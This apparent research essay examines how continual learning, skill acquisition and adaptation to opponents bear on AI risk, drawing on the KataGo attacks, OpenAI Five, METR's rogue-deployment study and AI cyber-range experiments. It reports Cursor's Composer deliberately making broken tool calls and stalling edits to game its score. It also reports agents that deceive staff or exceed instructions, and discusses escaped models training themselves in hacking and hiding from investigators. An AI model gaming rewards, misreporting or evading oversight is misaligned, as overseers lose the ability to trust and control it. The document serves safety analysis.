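AI research beyond human direction is the scenario most likely to require continual learning of new concepts. A frozen model can understand a new training method by reading about it if the method combines familiar ideas. But if Byrnes is right, reading would eventually stop being enough in a field that kept producing new concepts, each depending on the last. The next model would train on those discoveries and start with the concepts in its weights, so the limit applies only to concepts that accumulate between models. That limit might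 rarely slow research at today's pace of discovery, but at the pace *AI 2027* imagines, it could stop research until someone updated the weights.

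## Skill acquisition: becoming able to do new kinds of work

An agent can know every address, lorry and delivery window at the farm-machinery wholesaler and still send lorries out half empty. Planning deliveries is a skill the agent has to improve through practice.

The agent learns in a loop. It plans Tuesday's deliveries, and the dispatcher rejects the plan because two lorries would be half empty. The agent then has to work out which of its many decisions caused the problem. Perhaps it should have grouped the orders by district instead of by date. It changes its method and tries again. The loop has worked if the agent's plans also improve for routes it has never seen.

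Credit assignment means working out which decision mattered. It gets harder as tasks get longer, because the learner makes hundreds of decisions but gets only one verdict at the end.

The agent learns little when feedback is rare. The dispatcher comments on a plan every working day, which gives the agent about 65 comments in three months. But the wholesaler negotiates with its main supplier only once a year, so in the same three months the agent may learn nothing about negotiating. Late feedback is hard to interpret. If a dealer leaves six months after the agent changed the discount rules, prices and staff will have changed as well, and even a careful person might not know why the dealer left. The agent can also get good feedback without doing good work. If the dispatcher checks only how full the lorries are, the agent can fill them by holding back urgent orders.

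Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves for a given amount of experience. Suppose a new dispatcher becomes competent after 50 plans and a training method needs 10,000. The method might work well in a simulator, but on the job, at one plan per working day, it would take about 40 years.

### Training on answers a computer can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. This works best when a computer can do the scoring, for instance by running a program's tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one. Developers call training with this kind of scoring reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

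In a common version, the model attempts the same problem several times. If *rᵢ* is the score of attempt *i* and *r̄* is the average score, then the attempt's advantage is:

*Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄*

Training makes the steps in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the steps in the others less likely. This is a crude form of credit assignment, because a successful attempt may contain useless steps and training reinforces those too. But useful steps turn up more often in successes, so the errors in credit tend to average out over thousands of attempts. Training can use that many because each attempt takes little effort to check.

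The formula also makes it hard for a model to learn something it never gets right, because if every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the weights don't change. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail all of 16 attempts with probability 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, that probability is 99.8%. Developers deal with this by starting with easier problems or giving partial credit, but somebody has to design those problems and decide what earns credit.

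### Nesov's two kinds of continual learning

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI risk, argued around the end of 2025 that a model's first stage of training, on an enormous collection of text, gives it general but shallow intelligence. In his view, reinforcement learning gives it deep, creative intelligence, but only in the skills it practises. People choose those skills before release, so a model can be superb at competition mathematics and mediocre at work for which nobody built practice problems.

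Continual learning could therefore mean two very different things. An AI system might adapt to its current job at the shallow level, as the wholesaler's agent does when it picks up the company's customs. Or it might run reinforcement learning on itself. For example, it might notice that it plans deliveries badly, build practice problems with checkable answers, and train on them until it plans deliveries well.

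Nesov thinks the shallow kind could be worth a lot of money and displace enough workers to make politicians and the public take AI more seriously. But he doesn't think it would necessarily add much to the danger of human disempowerment or extinction, because the model's deep skills would be as narrow as before. He explicitly excludes systems that train themselves in new skills, and he limits the claim to roughly 2026 to 2028 because he expects later increases in computing power to make new methods possible.

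He expects the shallow kind first because AI companies serve many users at once from a single set of weights, and fully retraining a model for each user would ruin that efficiency. Early products might instead change a hundredth as many weights, or fewer. Nesov also distinguishes a very long context that works well from what he calls the "first day on the job" problem. He thinks solving that problem would take reinforcement learning aimed at the obscure things one particular instance deals with.

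One reader objected that continual learning would let AI carry out much longer tasks, which seemed dangerous in itself. Nesov replied by restating the difference between shallow and deep capability, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because a system that can keep a mediocre plan going for six months may be dangerous without any new deep skill. But the tasks AI can complete have been getting longer without continual learning. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites METR's finding that the length of task AI can reliably complete doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

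Another reader thought that even limited continual learning would make agents more competent at everything, including AI research, and so bring self-improving AI closer. This reader expected poor versions of it to come well before good ones, which might give people just enough time to react. A third reader agreed with Nesov about the next five years but expected continual learning to bring the dangers after that, probably with faster progress than language models alone would produce.

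There was also some doubt about whether the public would notice if a chatbot began learning from its users, since people who think chatbots already do this may not be alarmed when one does. One participant knew a professor who, in February 2024, gave students extra credit for asking ChatGPT to name the leading expert in the professor's field and correcting it if it named anyone other than the professor. The professor believed this was teaching the model.

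The weakest point in Nesov's argument is how much it depends on the skills a model has at release. When he wrote, competition mathematics was the clearest example of a deep skill. A year later, models could break into a hardened company network without help. If developers have already trained the deep skills that a dangerous plan needs, shallow adaptation might supply the rest.

### What Cursor's live updates achieve

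Cursor's coding model, Composer, is a good place to look for skills gained after release, because the company retrains it on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into scores and uses them to adjust all the weights. Cursor then releases the new version if tests find no new faults.

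Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many updates this took. These modest gains were in work that Composer could already do, so they aren't evidence that it learned a new kind of task.

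Engineers also had to watch the training. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid a bad score. Later, because part of the score came from its edits, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Engineers noticed it was editing less and less and changed the scoring.

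Jackson and colleagues argue that live users are harder to fool than a simulator because they want their work done. That seems right for faults that users notice. Users will notice a crash within minutes, but they might not notice a security hole for months, and by then training has already rewarded the code that contained it.

Cursor can train this way because it has an enormous number of users. The company had earlier used a similar method on Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. Composer's training signal is so noisy that it needs large batches of data to make progress, far more than a wholesaler with one dispatcher could supply. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would be closer to learning a job. It also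 expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will be judging a finished piece of work.

### Skill files that agents write for themselves

An agent might also acquire a skill by writing instructions for its later instances. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skill files on 87 tasks in fields ranging from natural science to office work. Human-written files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and scaffold. On one task, scheduling a factory whose machines have to stop for maintenance, the success rate rose from zero to 55.6%. In those successful runs, the models had been missing information rather than skill, since they could do the task once they had the file.

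The researchers also asked three agents to write their own files.

| Agent | No skill files | Its own files | Files written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three did worse with their own files than with none. The experiment left out most of the learning loop, so this result doesn't show that agents can't teach themselves. The instance that wrote the files had instructions not to solve the task, so it had no failures to learn from. A fresh instance then had to work from the files. *SkillFlow* (2026), which compares tests of this kind, notes that SkillsBench doesn't cover revising skills or drawing them from an agent's own attempts.

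Li and colleagues examined a small sample of runs and found that many agents had never opened the files. In another case, a file contained a confident instruction to convert from millimetres, and the agent's answer was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The researchers later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading as well, which weakens this example. The most successful self-written file named the exact components to fix and the items the checker would inspect, so it was an answer key that would be no use on a different case.

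*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that self-written files lowered scores by an average of only 1.3 percentage points on an earlier version of the benchmark. That test used other models and somewhat different tasks, so the larger losses don't mean that agents have become worse at writing skill files. Newer methods, such as SkillRevise, try to improve the files by revising them. Their results are also hard to compare. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that the current 87 tasks include only 79 of the 86 that SkillRevise used.

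### Learning games that come without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether a model can learn something unfamiliar. In its puzzle games, the player starts without knowing the rules or the goal, and has to work out both by exploring, then plan how to win. The games involve no language or specialist knowledge. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all of them, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

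By November, several models had nearly perfect scores. The table combines the best scores in ARC Prize's *Results* with standard-setup scores that Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative setup for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon uses each developer's own memory features. OpenAI's features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarise long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already found that similar features tripled an older model's score. So a large part of the apparent difference in learning ability is a difference in memory.

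The most surprising result is the sample efficiency of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and had expected people to remain more efficient than AI.

Astra's notes help explain how it did this. It described each game in a compact, code-like shorthand that recorded where objects were and what each control did. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and compared the program's predictions with what happened. A failed prediction means that the agent's model of the game is wrong somewhere, and the agent can often find the faulty rule. It can therefore learn a lot from one mistake, whereas the scoring method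 described earlier requires comparing many attempts to find out which steps helped.

Models can therefore learn quickly within a session, even though learning through weight updates still takes huge amounts of data. The comparison with people isn't quite even, because Astra starts with far more training than any person. Developers can also train their models on the public games before release, so some of the rise since March may come from practice on similar puzzles.

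The games are also much easier to learn than most jobs, because their rules don't change, every action gets an immediate response, and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize says that a perfect score doesn't demonstrate general intelligence. According to Faisal, ARC Prize's next test, due in early 2027, will require models to invent new ideas.

Astra's knowledge of a game is temporary unless something saves it. If an agent saved its maze program and a later instance could adapt it to a new maze, the agent would have acquired a lasting skill without any change to its weights. As with notes on lost chess games, this should work best for skills that an agent can put into words or code.

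### Whether automated AI research needs new skills

Some people think AI can't take over AI research until agents learn research skills on the job. Several safety researchers who study continual learning made a version of this argument in 2026. They said people become good researchers by making predictions, finding out why they were wrong and imitating more experienced colleagues. Agents collectively gain research experience much faster than any person, but nothing had made them as good at complete projects as capable people with years of practice. The researchers also knew of no one who had used notes and skill files to fully automate any major part of research, such as writing proposals, code or papers.

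Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August seems to contradict this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the measure as a way for the public to follow how much AI contributes to building its successors. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it.

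"Leading" means that AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The estimate depends on Claude's judgement of its own contribution, and 26% of the work may include a smaller share of the important decisions.

The two claims are compatible, because Anthropic measured how much research work Claude does, while the safety researchers asked whether agents get better at research by doing it. Anthropic's figures can't separate the causes of the steep rise in Claude's share since February, but it probably came from new models and better tools rather than from experience agents gained on the job. If so, AI can take on a large part of AI research without acquiring skills after release.

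Choosing what to work on is harder to automate, but AI systems have made progress on this too. The Next Web describes an internal Anthropic test of whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Choosing a next step is still a much smaller decision than choosing the direction of a research programme, and its results usually arrive sooner.

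In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* stated that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people. The company also argued that research would keep speeding up even if Claude never gained good research taste, because each person could direct much more work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on whether automating research would cause AI progress to accelerate or level off. It warned that new data might not settle the question, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

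Models can also gain new skills between releases. If AI agents build the practice problems and checkers for the next model, the company has automated much of the process that Nesov made an exception for. Two systems already do something similar on a small scale. In Absolute Zero, a model invents its own practice problems and learns by solving them. SICA edits its own scaffold, and its score on a set of programming problems rose from 17% to 53%. Both rely on work that a computer can check. Finding out whether a research direction is promising may take months and a large experiment, so systems like these would learn to judge research directions much more slowly.

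Automated AI research doesn't require a deployed model to acquire new skills if developers keep producing better models and can train the missing skills in advance. It would require this if research depended on skills that people can learn only through long experience or, as Byrnes argues, on chains of new concepts that a frozen model can't absorb.

### Which scenarios need skills that a model lacks at release

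Most of the catastrophe scenarios can rely on skills that models have at release, such as programming, hacking and persuasion. A plan that depends on a weapon nobody has built is an exception, because either the system or the people using it must learn to build it.

A stolen model doing AI research on its own would also get stuck at the first skill it lacked, unless it could train itself, build a better model or switch to a newer one.

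An escaped model could try reinforcement learning on itself if it had enough computing power. This would work well for hacking, because an attempt on a practice server either succeeds or fails, and the model can repeat it thousands of times. It would not work well for learning to deceive a security team, because the feedback comes late, if at all, and one bad mistake can end the plan. The model would therefore improve most easily at the sort of skill that developers have already trained, and would find it hardest to gain the judgement it needs to stay hidden.

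Humans could gradually lose influence without AIs learning any deep new skills, though shallow adaptation to particular jobs would speed up the loss. The job losses that Nesov hopes will alert people to the danger would be part of this scenario.

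## Adaptation to opponents: changing methods as others respond

When a method works against an opponent, the opponent responds and the method becomes less effective. This is different from a task that is merely hard. Planning deliveries can be very hard, but once the farm-machinery wholesaler's agent works out how to fill its lorries, the same method will work again next week, because the roads don't change in response. Cutting prices on Friday afternoons was a much easier idea, but it stopped working as soon as a competitor noticed it.

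Opponents can also study a system that doesn't change. They can run it thousands of times, look for situations it handles badly, and create those situations on purpose. Every instance of a frozen model has the same weights and therefore mostly the same weaknesses, so a countermeasure that stops one will probably stop the others. A model's answers vary somewhat from run to run, but a patient opponent can learn the range of that variation too.

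A fixed strategy can hold up against opponents who adapt. A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move at random, with equal chances, gives an opponent nothing to exploit, even over years of play. If both players do this, they are in what game theorists call an equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only their own strategy. But nobody knows an equilibrium strategy for breaking into networks or hiding from investigators, and a fixed system that is not playing one has flaws an opponent can find.

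### A model of repeated contests

A simple model shows how much adaptation could matter. Its numbers are illustrative. Suppose an attacker keeps trying to break into companies that share what they learn about attacks. Its first attempt has a 50% chance of success. After each attempt the defenders fix something, which halves the chance that the same attacker will succeed next time. The number of successes it can expect is:

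*1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1*

Whether the attacker continues for a hundred contests or a million, its expected total is only one success. If another attacker finds a new method after each contest, restoring its chance to one half, its expected total over 100 contests is 100 × 1/2 = 50 successes.

The table includes another attacker, which never learns in use. Its developer replaces it with a new version every ten contests, and each replacement also restores its chance of winning to one half.

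| Attacker | Expected successes in 100 contests | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes before the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 1 | 71% | 0.64 |
| New version every ten contests | 10 | Over 99.9% | 0.64 |
| Restores its chance every time | 50 | Over 99.9% | 1 |

Which column matters depends on the harm. Agents that live on stolen money need many successes, so the difference between 1 and 50 successes matters a lot to them. If a single success is enough for a catastrophe, an attacker that never changes already has a 71% chance of getting one. If the first failure ends everything, as it might for a rogue deployment that staff discover, bringing the chance of success back to one half each time helps very little. To last, such a deployment would need a much better chance in every contest. At 99%, it could expect 99 successes before its first failure.

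The result depends heavily on how fast the defenders learn. If each contest leaves the attacker with a fraction *r* of its previous chance, the total it can expect is:

*(1/2) ÷ (1 − r)*

Halving means *r* is 0.5, which gives a total of one success. If defenders remove a tenth of the attacker's chance each time, *r* is 0.9 and the total is five. If they remove a hundredth, the total is 50, with about 32 of those successes in the first 100 contests. An attacker that never changes can therefore do a lot of damage to defenders who are slow to respond.

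The model also assumes that all the defenders share their remedies. If they didn't, the attacker could move to a company that had never faced it and start again at one half. The model further assumes that every contest leaves the defenders better off, but if they clean up badly after an attack, the next one may be easier. In a RAND study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), one AI model came across a system that a different model had already partly broken into, and used that progress to save time and money.

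Finally, the model gives the adaptive attacker new methods without requiring it to find them. A real attacker would have to search for them, and some failed attempts would warn the defenders.

### The flaw in superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides the clearest evidence of what an opponent can do to a fixed system. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program by having it play against KataGo, whose weights stayed fixed. The attacking program could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it couldn't see the weights.

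The first attack beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game with the attacker ahead on points. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

So the researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program. This took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo and uncovered a more serious flaw. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, and often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is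 much stronger than the best human players. Even when it examined ten million positions per move, KataGo lost 72% of games.

The attacker is a poor Go player that human amateurs can beat. It wins only because it has found this flaw. People can also exploit the flaw easily once they know about it. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games without computer help.

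KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. By the following May, the old attacker won none of its 50 games against the new version with KataGo at a low search setting. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It still used a ring but built it slightly differently.

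*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three more thorough defences. The numbers in brackets show how many positions KataGo, or the program that replaced it, examined per move.

| Defence | Result against earlier attackers | Result against a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Longer practice on ring positions | Never lost to the original ring attacker | Lost 56% of games (65,536) |
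| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Lost a few percent of games | Lost 42% of games (65,536) |
| A different type of neural network | Lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker (512) | Lost 78% of games (65,536) |

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds of repair, for instance, an independently trained attacker won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but 4% when it examined 4,096. Yet every defended program still had some version of the ring flaw, and one also had a new flaw that involved giving away two stones for no reason.

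Attackers that didn't change did badly too. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, and in their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much as repairing the program. Whichever side had trained last usually had the advantage. This fits the idea behind the repeated-contest model, although a real defender doesn't halve the attacker's chance as exactly as the one in the model. One remedy Tseng and colleagues suggest is a defender that keeps updating while an attacker tries to learn its weaknesses, which would be a form of continual learning.

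*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still cites the attacks on KataGo as an example of the imperfections in programs trained this way.

But people did the adapting in these experiments. They chose when to retrain each program and paid for the computing power. The attacker needed more than 1,100 days of graphics-processor time, spread over many processors at once, to recover against the December 2022 repair. The experiments show how vulnerable a fixed system can be, but not that an AI system could find new methods by itself in the middle of a contest.

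### Thousands of matches against OpenAI Five

A fixed system can also withstand opponents for a long time. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. It trained for ten months, mostly by playing against itself, and beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The match used a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 playable characters.

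A few days later, OpenAI let the public play against it. OpenAI knew that clever players could exploit weaknesses in an earlier one-on-one bot, and it wanted to find out whether they could do the same to the team version. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, the bots' learning was switched off, so every team faced the same opponent.

Over four days, OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of the games. It lost 42 games, to 29 teams. Abandoned games raise the win rate slightly, because 3,140 of the wins came when the human team quit. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

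The human players tried hard to find weaknesses and shared what they discovered. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first human win came after 459 games and more than six hours. Most winning teams won only once or twice, but one team won ten games. ONE Esports, a gaming news site, attributes that winning streak to consistent split-pushing, which means attacking different parts of the map at once instead of meeting the other team in one big fight. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots.

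Thousands of contests barely reduced OpenAI Five's success rate, whereas the illustrative model predicts a rate close to zero after ten. One explanation is that opponents had little time to adapt. Most teams played only a few games, and a strategy that needs great skill spreads more slowly than a trick anyone can copy. KataGo's attackers, by contrast, had a copy of its network to practise on and could play it as often as they liked. If the winning team had had a copy of OpenAI Five and six months to prepare a guide for everyone else, the results might have been very different.

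Language models have exploitable flaws as well. NIST, the US standards agency, helped analyse the results of a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model.

### METR's assessment of agents inside four companies

The games have fixed rules, and opponents in them can't call the police or disconnect the network. METR's assessment of rogue deployments is closer to dangerous AI scenarios. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about their capabilities and how staff used them.

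For METR's *Progress Report* (2026), researchers tested agents on six sets of standard tasks, four of them their own, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. They also drew on what the companies reported about their agents' everyday work.

Agents did best when progress was easy to check. They could find security flaws, speed up programs, and rebuild a complex program without seeing its source code, and they finished some projects that would take human experts weeks. They did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth, or working out what an adversary would do.

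Agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments because they had the technical skill and enough access. They also had a possible motive, since they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish hard tasks or appear to finish them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, so the most likely motive was something like getting more computing power for a difficult job.

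Agents couldn't have hidden a deployment of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. In both cases, people would be responding to what the agent did. Launching a copy is mostly a technical problem, but surviving an investigation requires guessing what the investigators know and what they will check next.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) offers an explanation for this weakness. Agents do well when they can make many small attempts, quickly see whether each one worked, and improve from there, but they do badly when such attempts are difficult or risky. Hiding from people is very risky because a failed attempt can give investigators a clue.

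These results show that in early 2026, even models with impressive technical skills were weak in contests against people. They don't show that the agents failed because they couldn't learn after release. The agents might have done much better with frozen weights if their judgement had been better, and updating their weights every night might not have improved that judgement.

The assessment was a pilot with important limits. Companies could ask for redactions and could withdraw silently before approving the use of their private information. METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly supported nor particularly relevant. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. The published findings predate the models that broke into AISI's hardened network, so they may understate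 what agents could do by the end of the year.

### Networks with active defenders

AISI's network had no active defenders, and most tests of hacking ability don't either. Sperisen and colleagues argue that such tests are almost too easy to be informative. They recommend tests with active defenders but warn that these cost much more to build and that their results depend on how good the defenders are.

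Some researchers have tried using AI agents as defenders. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 attack two simulated networks for an hour, first with no defence and then with three different defences. They measured its progress by counting how many files, called flags, it captured from those they had hidden on the machines.

| Defence | Flags captured, 6-machine network | Flags captured, 30-machine network |
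|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent protecting one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| An agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent in control of all the machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A good defence greatly reduced the attacker's success and cost very little. Opus 4.6 itself defended all 30 machines from one central position using $1.31 worth of computing. Protecting a single machine hardly helped. In the smaller network, the defender secured one web server within five minutes, but the attacker got in through the same vulnerability on a second server. The paper's headline claim that defenders reduced attackers' success to between 0 and 55% leaves out these weaker defences, under which the attacker still captured 60 to 70% of the flags.

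The successful defenders had the advantage of administrator access to every machine they protected, and in the larger network they made every server unreachable. A real company usually can't do that, because its customers and staff need the servers. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports a similar problem with measuring defence. In 23 contests between AI attackers and AI defenders, the defenders did better when the researchers did not constrain them, but there was no significant difference under a stricter definition of success.

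Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mostly work for Alias Robotics, which makes one of the defending models they tested, or for a company that runs cyber exercises. Several of them also took part in a larger experiment, reported in *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026). In its 20 contests, Opus 4.6 imitated the methods of five known state-backed hacking groups. Every contest had an AI defender, which started half an hour before the attacker.

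The result depended only on the network, not on which group the attacker was imitating or which of two models was defending. The attacker broke in and took over between 2 and 12 machines in all ten contests on a simulated company network, but in all ten on a simulated military network, the defenders held out or the contest ended in stalemate.

The experiment can't show that the defenders caused the military result, because each contest lasted only about six hours. In the earlier study, an attacker with no opponent had needed about 48 hours to take over the military network fully, and about 4 hours for the company network. The attacker might have failed in six hours even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues reply that more time wouldn't have helped, because the attackers had run out of ideas and were repeating the same scans. That seems plausible for those attackers, though a 48-hour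 contest would have settled it.

The earlier study did compare the same networks with and without a defender, and gave the attacker as much time as it needed. Opus 4.6 took over all 16 machines on the military network when it had no opponent, but none when another copy of the model defended it. On the company network, a defender made the attacker's progress three times slower and reduced the number of machines it took by 45%. Defence can help a great deal, but how much varies widely with the network and the defender. A smaller defending model locked itself out of the company network, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defence.

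### What a frozen model can do against an opponent

These experiments also provide good evidence that frozen models can adapt. When the defender closed one server, the attacker moved to another without being told to. In eight of the ten contests on the company network, attackers took over the software the defender used to manage its machines and sent their own commands through it. Nothing in their instructions about the groups they were imitating suggested this. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another test of hacking agents, found that the agents altered their attacks to get past the defences on individual machines, although they still left warning signs under pressure from defenders.

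Such adaptation happens in the context window, and a broadly trained model has many methods available. A frozen model is therefore much less predictable than a fixed plan. Suppose, again for illustration, that it has 100 independent ways into a network, each with a 50% chance of working the first time and no chance afterwards. If it keeps a list of the ones it has used, it will succeed in 50 of 100 contests on average, as many as the attacker that invents a new method every time. Durable memory is enough in this case, until the model has used every method.

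Real methods are rarely so independent. A company that discovers one stolen password may change all of them, and a cloud provider that starts checking customers' identities stops many kinds of fake account at once. The attackers' repeated scanning of the military network also suggests that a model can run out of useful ideas long before its time is up. It is hard to tell whether the model lacked better ideas or failed to recall ones it had learned.

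A new version of the model may solve this problem. One of Irregular's test sets covers complete attacks, in which a model has to plan, adapt and recover when a step fails. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of them and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in 59%. Similarly, Berner and colleagues trained a replacement for OpenAI Five from scratch in two months, and it won over 98% of its games against the version that had beaten the world champions.

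In the repeated-contest model, a new version every ten contests raises the expected number of successes from 1 to 10, which closes less than half of the gap. New versions might close more of it if each were also stronger than the last, which the model doesn't include. But defenders can upgrade too, and if both sides do so at the same time, the attacker may gain nothing. A rogue agent will often be the last to get a company's newest model, since the company can use it for defence before releasing it.

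Some contests also end too quickly for adaptation to matter. The attackers on the simulated company network won within two or three hours. A system that could do irreversible damage in an afternoon wouldn't need a plan for the following month, and the defenders would learn from the attack too late to help. This is the best reason not to treat adaptation as a requirement for every catastrophe, and it is strongest when one success is enough.

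Agents that have to survive on rented or hacked machines can't win once and then stop. A large enough collection of methods might keep them going for some time, but after that they have to find new ones while the people hunting them also look for new methods.

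## How lasting updates affect goals and safety tests

The danger an AI system poses depends on its goals and how well its safeguards work, as well as on its capabilities. A lasting update can therefore raise risk without making the system more capable.

Memories of mundane preferences can change how an agent does unrelated work. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that remembers its user's habit of skimming novels. When the user asks it to merge a large product catalogue, the agent chooses a "quick" check of the data over a "comprehensive" one. The researchers built 105 scenarios like this, where the remembered preferences had nothing to do with the job. Across eight models, such memories shifted between 38% and 83% of the critical settings to worse values, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral memories. The researchers refined the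 scenarios to make models fail, so these are worst cases.

A rough formula shows how much it matters what a system tries to do. The chance of harm in one session is:

*chance the system tries × chance it succeeds if it tries × chance the safeguards miss it*

Suppose a system tries something harmful in one session out of 10,000, succeeds half the time, and gets past the safeguards a tenth of the time. Harm then occurs once in 200,000 sessions. Making the system capable enough to succeed every time would only double that rate, whereas a change in its goals that made attempts 100 times as common would multiply it by 100.

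*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post by several safety researchers, describes three ways an agent's goals could change. The agent might drift towards whatever its job rewards, reach new conclusions about its goals and save those conclusions, or pick up values from other instances through shared memory.

### Rewards met on the job

Before release, developers choose the tasks a model practises on and can remove any that reward cheating. After release, the rewards come from the job itself, and nobody has checked whether they encourage cheating. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. Cursor's Composer similarly learned, on a small scale, to make broken tool calls to avoid bad scores.

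In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that saved its experiences over 100 rounds while its model's weights stayed fixed. It behaved well at first. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. It concluded that refunds lead to high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

In another of their experiments, a coding agent worked on ordinary programming problems for three rounds and distilled its strategies into notes. With the notes in context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as references raised the rate to 66.9%. Models that trained themselves on problems they had invented also became less safe, but gradually. Extra safety training raised one such model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below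 its score before self-training.

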